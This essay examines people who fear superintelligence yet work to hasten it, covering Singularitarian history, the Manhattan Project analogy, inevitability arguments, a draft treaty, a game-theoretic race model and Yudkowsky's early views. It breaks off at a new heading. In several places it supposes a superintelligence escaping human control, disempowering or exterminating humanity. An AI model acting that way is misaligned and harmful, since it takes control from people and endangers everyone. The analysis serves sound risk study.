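# Hastening superintelligence while fearing it: the ethics and strategy of acceleration

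## A transition seen as unavoidable, dangerous and worth hastening

Singularitarianism is a movement of people who expect technology to produce superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human thinking ability in virtually every domain, and who work to bring it about quickly and safely. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend, and nobody has yet solved it for a system much cleverer than its makers. Speed and safety can therefore conflict, because if superintelligence comes a year sooner and alignment research goes no faster, researchers have a year less to finish. Some people nevertheless believe both that superintelligence could kill or disempower humanity and that they should help to bring it about soon. They have defended that position in several ways since the 1990s, and not all of their defences are consistent with one another.

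### The movement and its name

Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian circle of technological optimists, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity, a hypothetical future time when technological progress becomes extremely fast and radically changes the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, wanted the word to require more than belief. He asked Plus for ownership of the term and wrote in the edit history of the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject, "I define the term to involve activism." In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he used it for someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about.

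The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word "singularitarian" a looser meaning and a far larger audience. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) applies it to anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it will mean for their own life. He describes the singularity as a period, "neither utopian nor dystopian", in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expects it around 2045. He bases this forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his models, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of its first years.

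Kurzweil recalls that at a conference in 2003, he and the computer scientist Bill Joy were almost the only speakers to take exponential change into account. Joy had responded to it in 2000 by calling on scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research, while Kurzweil rejects giving up whole fields and wants faster work on defensive technologies.

The label has since faded. By 2013, *Singularitarianism*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, treated the activist sense as the original one and listed looser senses beside it. AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to the field, notes that alignment researchers now seldom speak of a singularity. The combination of fear and haste persists, however. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic,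 the developer of Claude, as companies that warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it.

### Why the premises leave the speed open

People who hold this view start from three premises. Superintelligence will come anyway, because if one person, company or country declines to build it, another will. It may be catastrophic. It could also bring enormous good, such as cures for disease, an end to poverty and, Kurzweil hopes, lives as long as people want.

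They have in mind an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. This includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs, whether to machines or to the few people who command the machines. It excludes any disaster from which humanity recovers, however terrible. Ordinary industries can learn from their accidents, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody in a position to learn from it.

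Let *p(T)* be the probability of an existential catastrophe if superintelligence arrives in year *T*. Someone who accepts the three premises believes that *T* is finite, that *p(T)* is well above zero, and that a good outcome would be worth a great deal. These beliefs don't determine whether superintelligence should come sooner, which depends on how *p* changes with *T* and on what people lose with each year of waiting.

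Suppose two people put *p*(2030) at 20 percent. One expects alignment research to lower the figure to 10 percent by 2035. The other expects less careful developers to catch up by then, and puts *p*(2035) at 30 percent. They agree on every premise, but the second has a reason to hurry, while the first has a reason to wait unless five years without superintelligence would do more harm than ten percentage points of added risk.

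People have drawn at least four practical conclusions. Some want to race, as Yudkowsky did in 2000, when he held that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the singularity "as fast as possible". Others take the approximate date as given and try to influence who gets there first and how carefully, for instance by joining a leading developer. A third group wants to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to do in September 2026. They can accept that superintelligence will come, provided they believe somebody can delay it. A fourth group refuses to take part even though they think the work will go on without them, as a chemist may refuse to make a weapon that a colleague will make instead.

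If superintelligence would arrive on the same day whatever anyone did, nobody could hasten it. So people who set out to hasten it and say that it will come anyway must mean that it is certain to arrive eventually, but that people can affect when. If they can bring the date forward, then on the face of it they can also push it back, so they cannot excuse hastening it by saying that their actions made no difference.

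For such a person, the relevant measure of an act is its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. If an engineer joins a developer and makes its training runs 10% more efficient, but the runner-up for the job would have managed nearly as much, her counterfactual effect on when superintelligence arrives is small. Any good she hopes to do there must be discounted in the same way, which people who use this argument to reject blame do not always mention.

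Companies make judgments of this kind too. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spend eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason makes sense only if the others would go slower without the material, so by Anthropic's own reckoning one developer's actions affect the pace of the rest.

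### What people speed up

Strictly, acceleration is any act that makes superintelligence arrive sooner than it otherwise would. In debates, people also use the word more loosely, and those who disagree about acceleration often mean different things by it.

Reaching a capability sooner is closest to the strict sense of hastening. A developer can train a system that does what no earlier system could, and outsiders may not hear of it for months. METR learned of three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026 but had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves on average about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is weak as a measurement but good evidence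 that the staff were using the model. A company that keeps a system from its customers can still use it to build the next one, so delaying a release need not delay superintelligence.

Deploying a capability sooner is a different act, in which a company releases an existing system to customers or the public. Deployment exposes people to misuse and accidents, but it also lets governments and independent researchers see what the technology can do. It affects when superintelligence arrives indirectly, through the revenue it brings in and the competition it provokes. OpenAI distinguishes between development and deployment in *Research acceleration* (2026), its September account of AI's role in the company's research. There it commits to responding to an unacceptable risk by slowing or stopping "our development or deployment" of systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

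People also use "acceleration" to mean enlarging the field by founding a company, raising capital, buying chips or drawing students into the subject. This may have a large effect on when superintelligence arrives, but the effect is hard to trace because money and people that arrive for one purpose move on to another. Some of the growth goes into safety research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a second report from November 2026, OpenAI counted 77 percent more documented workweeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, the largest absolute increase among its major research areas. The count is the company's own, and it measures effort rather than whether safety research kept up with the systems it was meant to make safe.

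A person can, without contradiction, want every finished model released quickly, so that the public learns early what is coming, and also want the training of stronger models slowed. A developer can just as coherently do the reverse, and hurry to build the most capable system to use in alignment research without releasing it.

### Neighbouring positions

Effective accelerationists, a loose online movement that took its name in 2022, also want AI to advance as fast as possible. Most of them think the danger of extinction is small or imaginary, and many regard technological growth as good in itself. If they are right, haste needs little defence, because delay only postpones the benefits. The people discussed here have a harder position to defend, because they accept that the danger is real and must explain why haste is justified despite it.

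People who want a ban share the fear, and often the hope of great benefits too, but they reject the premise that superintelligence will come anyway. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read METR's findings as grim but still insisted, "We could stop the labs." He added that the labs could also choose to stop. He did not claim that either was likely, and advocates of a ban don't have to. They argue that the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make, so treating superintelligence as inevitable might help bring it about.

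New evidence would affect these groups differently. Proof that governments could verify and enforce a worldwide halt would weaken the reluctant accelerator's case, which rests partly on the belief that they cannot. It would hardly affect an effective accelerationist, who does not want a halt. If alignment were proved easy, the two would have little left to disagree about.

### How near the date may be

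AI has begun to contribute to its own development, which makes the question of speed more pressing. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human work. If this went far enough, the pace of progress would no longer depend on how quickly human researchers can think, and the time available for safety work could shrink abruptly.

Writers put the threshold in different places. OpenAI applies the term to AI accelerating the development of future AI systems, which has already started. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and builds its own successor without any human intervention, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have. Current AI development lies somewhere between the two. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) gives an example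 from pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, they said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI estimated that by October its agents were finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 percent in March, but cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did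 before, with AI assistance probably responsible for most of the gain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

Even on the lower figures, a given speed-up now removes a larger share of the remaining time because the expected dates are nearer. When Kurzweil wrote in 2005 of a singularity in 2045, bringing it forward by six months would have removed one-eightieth of the time left. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher is sixteen months from November 2026, so six months would be more than a third of that interval, though the target may slip and an automated researcher is not yet a superintelligence. OpenAI says in the same September account that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive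 self-improvement, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace.

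## The claim that someone will build it anyway (from 1942)

### The race against a German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of plutonium research at the University of Chicago, warned his superiors that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have any. He had no intelligence reports to support this. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Compton assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew and might have started sooner. His guess was reasonable, and it helped turn American research into the Manhattan Project, the crash programme that built the bomb. People who develop AI while fearing it have often had this example in mind, as Sam Altman did in 2015 when he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk.

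Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, joined the bomb project very reluctantly. He told the story to a historian in 1989 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. Early in 1939 he realised that a bomb might be possible, and he spent months in distress over whether to work on it. That August he consulted his old professor in Poland, who wouldn't advise him but said he wouldn't do such work himself. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and Rotblat took a plan for a bomb to the head of his laboratory, James Chadwick. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes in *leaving manhatten project*, Rotblat explains that he wanted the Allies to have the bomb only to deter Germany from using one, and that he never imagined the Allies using it themselves.

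By the end of 1942, the Germans had judged that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, and they never expanded their research into an industrial programme. British intelligence had reached much the same view by the end of 1943. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept it as final while any evidence remained unexplained. The British had found no German bomb programme, but nobody could prove that there wasn't one. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies to inspect German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have remained doubtful until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German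 materials and scientists.

Little of this reached the people doing the work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that most of them did not learn how far behind Germany was until after the war. In *always the target*, the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER) reports that officials had apparently ruled out Germany as the first target by May 1943. It also reports that David Hawkins, the historian of the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, said his colleagues had no idea of this.

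Rotblat found out early because Chadwick, by then head of the British mission, told him in October 1944. He already had doubts. That March he had heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. He had also inferred from the size of the American effort, and how long it was taking, that Germany was unlikely to be close to finishing a bomb. Once the Germans were out of the race, Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account*, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would fail.

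The reason for staying that Rotblat heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers, and the majority, in his view, were content to let somebody else decide what to do with the result. Rotblat, who had left, was recalling this forty years later, but Richard Feynman, who stayed, was no kinder to himself. According to CERN Courier, Feynman told the BBC shortly before his death that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. Rotblat's colleagues never had to answer his argument, because the security officers forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving.

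The claim that Germany would build the bomb anyway turned out to be false. Few of the scientists could check it, and only one of them acted on the answer when it came. Someone who joins an AI company to beat a rival might therefore decide beforehand what news about the rival would make them leave. The comparison is limited because Compton had to guess what the Germans were doing, whereas today's AI developers in the United States and China sell their models and publish their results, so everyone knows the rivals exist. It is harder to know how fast they would go if the leader stopped. The Soviet Union did build a bomb, in 1949, but the American project had made that easier, because the Soviets copied a design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to them from Los Alamos.

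### Vinge's argument and Joy's proposal

Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the same reasoning to thinking machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and thought it might cause human extinction. Yet he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought competition would defeat safety rules too, because a machine with strict rules built into its mind would be less capable than an unrestricted one, and competitors would favour the latter.

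This is a good argument against a ban in one country. It is weaker in the case Vinge raises, where all governments are afraid, because they then share an interest in preventing anyone from building it. To show that they would fail, he would have to show that they could not detect a hidden project or could not trust one another enough to try. In 1993 a hidden project was easy to imagine, since Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might also emerge from computer networks or from people working very closely with computers. He did not conclude that anyone should race. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and held that people were still free to set the initial conditions. He recommended more work on tools that amplify human intelligence, including chess tournaments for teams of people and computers.

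Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought that people could stop developing dangerous technologies. He dated his alarm to a meeting with Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Self-replication frightened him most, because a machine that copies itself can spread, while a bomb goes off only once. He proposed giving up the most dangerous research, which he called relinquishment. He learned from the atomic scientists' experience that a process can gather a momentum of its own. As a precedent for relinquishment, he cited the United States' decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons without waiting for other countries. However, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

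In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. Max More, a leading Extropian, focused on enforcement. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect, and argued that forcing the whole world to comply would create a "frightening dystopia".

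The Foresight Institute's *fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* reproduces a passage in which Kurzweil accepts relinquishment "at the right level", by which he meant narrow rules, such as a ban on building machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. But if scientists can hold back one capability for safety's sake, competition does not make every capability inevitable. Kurzweil and Joy disagreed about how broad a prohibition people could enforce, and Joy's would have extended to three whole fields of science.

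### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean that somebody will build it eventually, that it will arrive at about the same date whatever they personally do, or that no joint action by governments and companies could prevent it. A person can believe any one of these without the others, and they imply very different courses of action.

Even if somebody will eventually build superintelligence, the date is still open. In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 compares its arrival to death, which nobody can avoid but most people are glad to postpone. The certainty of death is no reason to hasten it, and someone who is certain that superintelligence will come can likewise prefer 2060 to 2030.

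If one person's choices don't affect when superintelligence arrives, an engineer who joins a developer deserves neither blame for hastening it nor credit for bringing its cures sooner. She would need a reason to join other than speed, such as making the system safer.

If her work would bring the date forward by a month, on the other hand, then staying away would leave it a month later. She cannot delay the date beyond the point that everyone else's efforts would reach, but she might speed up every developer at once by publishing an important method. This asymmetry does not help the accelerator's case, because someone who can do more to hasten a danger than to delay it has, if anything, more reason to be careful.

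The remaining claim is that no joint action could prevent superintelligence. Of the three claims, only this one would make a ban hopeless, and it is difficult to establish because it is a prediction about something governments have not yet tried.

### Holding a technology back

In 2009 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed a careful version of the inevitability claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He suggested that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He gave no date, and the conjecture depends on that work continuing. Someone can accept it and still think that governments could delay superintelligence for fifty years, or that researchers could solve alignment first.

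In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition strengthens the case for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that societies adapt to it more than they direct it. He treated determinism as a matter of degree. A society may refuse a useful technology, but rivals that adopt it may grow richer or stronger and eventually force that society to adopt it too. Japan's rulers, for example, let their firearms stagnate for two centuries while they kept most foreigners out, but this became too dangerous once American warships arrived in 1853. Competition over AI is intense, so Dafoe's argument supports Vinge's premise. It also implies that successful restraint would require an arrangement under which nobody falls behind by holding back.

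Biologists provided the best-known example of scientists stopping themselves. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared the experiments could create new pathogens. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. Because the research resumed after seven months, Asilomar is a better precedent for pacing (limiting the speed of development to what safety work can match) than for a ban. The pause was also comparatively easy, because a small community did the work, largely on public money, and no company yet had a fortune at stake.

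A more lasting prohibition applies to human germline editing, which makes changes to DNA that can be inherited by later generations. Dozens of countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists across the world condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sent him to prison for three years. The norm survived, and no race followed. But editing embryos gives a country no quick advantage over its neighbours, since any benefit would take a generation to appear. With superintelligence the incentive to cheat would be far stronger, and a single breach might be disastrous.

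### A fixed course or a treaty

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argue that whether restraint can succeed depends on how quickly a technology gives an advantage. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that barriers may delay but that will still reach the valley floor. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Two men independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

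They think the apparent counterexamples are cases where restraint required little sacrifice. Countries could do without nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, and human cloning would take decades to yield a competitive advantage. Where a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, they say, attempts to forgo it fail, as happened with nuclear weapons and with the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They put full automation in this category. Since they also expect it to bring great abundance and cures that could extend billions of lives, they want to hasten it. They do not discuss extinction, so a reluctant accelerator can use their argument that full automation is inevitable but needs a separate argument for risking extinction.

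Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had the telephone. But nobody was trying to prevent the telephone, so the example has little bearing on what governments could do together. Nuclear weapons also support Mechanize's argument less than they first appear to. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between fifteen and twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s, and today nine do. Sweden abandoned its programme and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had already built. But the leading powers kept their arsenals, which is discouraging because a ban on superintelligence would have to begin with the countries leading its development.

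In *Technocalvinism*, whose title alludes to Calvin's doctrine of predestination, Drago complains that the Mechanize founders' claim of inevitability can't be proved wrong. Whenever people hold a technology back, the founders can reply that it offered no decisive advantage. He cites the wheel, which people in ancient Mexico put on toys but never on carts, and renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with coal. He adds that if the founders really believed their cause was inevitable, they wouldn't need to do anything for it, yet their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers.

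That last objection would succeed against someone who thinks the date is fixed. Barnett and colleagues concede that barriers cause delay, so they can consistently hire people to bring the date forward. But they cannot also dismiss delay as pointless, since the years at stake are the same ones they are trying to save. *human agency at stake*, a LessWrong post about the same essay, draws on the distinction between determinism and fatalism. A determinist may count people's decisions among the causes of what happens, whereas a fatalist thinks the outcome would be the same whatever they decided. The founders' evidence about invention supports at most a loose determinism, but their image of the stream suggests fatalism.

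In November 2025, a month after the essay appeared, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised and expensive chips that few companies can make. Vinge did not foresee this, and the proposal relies on it, because inspectors could count the chips.

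The coalition would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Developers would need its approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, which it would monitor, and it would leave smaller runs alone. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that much computation. The coalition would also trace existing chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Countries that did not join could face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

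Better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips, so the draft also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence. The research ban looks like the weaker half of the plan, because inspectors can count chips but would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find out what researchers are working on.

Scher and colleagues agree with Mechanize that one country's restraint achieves little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two powers without worldwide enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. They think the companies face a collective action problem, and cite Musk, who has explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him. The treaty they propose might only postpone superintelligence, potentially by decades, but that is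 its purpose. They acknowledge that it would give up real benefits and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think it would have worked technically if governments had adopted it when they wrote, but that further progress in AI could make it less effective, and they admit that governments lack the political will.

### When a state would rather pause

Political will depends partly on what governments think is in their interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether a self-interested state would always rather race, as many critics of a moratorium assume. In the model, the state's preference depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

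The players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each decides once whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, it keeps control of its superintelligence with probability *s*, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85 from expert surveys, leaving a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses goes more slowly, but if it still wins, its system is certain to be safe.

A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the rival gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*, where *C* is the harm from the catastrophe. An influential earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman did not let this harm exceed the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues do, since a state might well think extinction is worse than victory is good.

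The chance of winning depends on the frontrunner's advantage in capability, Δ, and on a measure of uncertainty, σ. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). This is one-half when the states are equally capable and approaches 1 as Δ grows. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ.

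Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. By comparing expected payoffs, Roussel and colleagues derive two conditions. If the rival is pausing, the state does at least as well by pausing when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If the rival is racing, it does at least as well by pausing when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

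In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. The table shows one state's expected payoff for three values of *C*, one below both thresholds, one between them and one above both.

| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
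|---|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both states race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both race and get 0.28 each, although they would have got 0.50 each by both pausing. This is the trap Vinge described. When *C* is 10, a state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other.

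When *C* is 4, each state does best by copying its rival. If both expect a race, both race and prove each other right, but if both expect a pause, neither gains by breaking it. Each state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 31 percent chance that its rival will. So the belief that someone will build it anyway can be self-fulfilling, and a government that spreads it makes a race more likely.

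When one state is ahead, the two states pause at different values of *C*. If Δ is 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader will pause whatever its rival does once *C* reaches about 1.4, but the laggard will not join it until *C* is about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call subversion. A smaller prize for the winner makes pausing easier. With *W* at 0.7, evenly matched states will keep to a mutual pause once *C* passes about 0.8.

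The threshold of 1.6 is easy to meet. A government meets it if it sees the gap between losing the race and catastrophe as twice the gap between winning and losing, and most people would surely put extinction much further below losing than that. Governments are less likely to accept the 15 percent figure. The model also assumes that a state can go faster only by giving up safety in proportion. A government that thinks it can gain a lot of speed for very little extra risk would agree to stop only if it feared catastrophe much more than these figures suggest.

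Roussel and colleagues also assume that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe and that one of the states then builds it. Their moratorium is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to the decades-long halt in the draft treaty. Nobody knows whether a pause of any length would solve alignment. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but someone always wins in their formulas, so σ actually measures how much the outcome depends on luck. They acknowledge that a real contest would involve many moves and that more players would probably make restraint harder.

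Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, warnings from researchers and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. This shows that concern has spread, but not that any leader would give up a lead because of it, and Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is currently limited. Inspections like those in the draft treaty would make the most difference to governments that fear catastrophe enough to join a mutual pause but not enough to pause alone, because inspections would give each government reason to believe that the others had stopped.

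## Yudkowsky's turn from hastening superintelligence to opposing it (from 1996)

The institute behind the 2025 draft treaty began in 2000 as an attempt to build superintelligence quickly. Its co-founder, Yudkowsky, first argued publicly for hastening superintelligence and later for opposing it. He has written at length about the mistake he thinks led him to his earlier position.

### The case for maximum speed

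As a teenager, Yudkowsky borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and read that "the world will pass beyond our understanding". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list post, he recalls that he first thought Vinge was right and then knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading the book, in November 1996, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" at age seventeen. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), his announcement of the essay, gave its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

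A later version of the essay opens with a calculation that Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs as capable as humans take over the research. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, and the next takes six months. The intervals add up to

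2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so computing speed would grow without limit in four years. Yudkowsky expected computers to match the processing power of the brain in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner. The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took twice as much as the one before, the faster researchers would only just keep up, and the doublings would stay two years apart. Papworth was unimpressed by this kind of extrapolation, and quoted a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

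*The Singularitarian Principles*, which Yudkowsky published in 2000 and revised in April 2001, makes a fuller case for haste. Yudkowsky wrote that about 150,000 people die every day and that delay would condemn many of the living to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted to keep them. He also expected nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules, to cause a short planet-wide war. He argued that somebody would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence first, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience.

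He nevertheless refused to support restrictions on nanotechnology. He argued that governments could delay a technology only by coercion, which would push the work into secret laboratories run by rogue states or terrorists and teach legislators to regulate AI. He compared steering the future this way to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". This left speed as the only way to escape the danger. A quarter of a century later, nobody has built the weapons he feared, so his deadline, like the one Compton guessed at in 1942, was not real.

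Human survival wasn't Yudkowsky's only aim. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors". In the *Principles* he considered a "Shiva-Singularity", named after the Hindu god of destruction, in which any superintelligence would certainly exterminate humanity. He thought people might still share the goal of bringing it about, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age.

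### The step he left out

In September 2008 Yudkowsky set out the argument he had believed eleven years earlier. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* is a reconstruction from memory, and he warns in it that memory is fallible and that he found his old writings too painful to reread. The argument begins with doubt about whether life has any meaning. Let *q* be the probability that it has, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero, so the expected value of building a superintelligence is

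*q* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *q*) × 0.

The same holds for not building one. The second term is zero in both cases and cannot affect the choice, so a person should act as if life has meaning, however small *q* is. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to work out what that meaning is. The young Yudkowsky concluded that the problem was too hard for humans and that they needed a superintelligence to solve it.

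Yudkowsky responded to fears that a superintelligence would kill everyone by arguing that either killing everyone was right, so nobody should object, or nothing was right, so refusing to build the machine was no better than building it.

This leaves out the case that most people fear, in which killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway. He had assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would do it. *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of the 2008 essays, identifies the flaw as equating "right", without justification, with an argument that would compel every possible mind. Philosophers call this kind of belief moral internalism, the view that whoever recognises a moral truth is thereby moved to act on it.

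Under that assumption, a superintelligence would be good whenever it arrived, so waiting a year would gain nothing while another year's deaths occurred. Without the assumption, those deaths must be weighed against any safety gained by waiting. At 150,000 a day, they come to about 55 million a year, or 0.9 percent of the six billion people alive in 2000. Even if a superintelligence would have prevented all of them, a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would have saved more of the people then alive, in expectation, than it lost.

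The older texts match his memory. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been sure "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether a superintelligence's ethics would resemble human kindness.

### From building a mind to designing its goals

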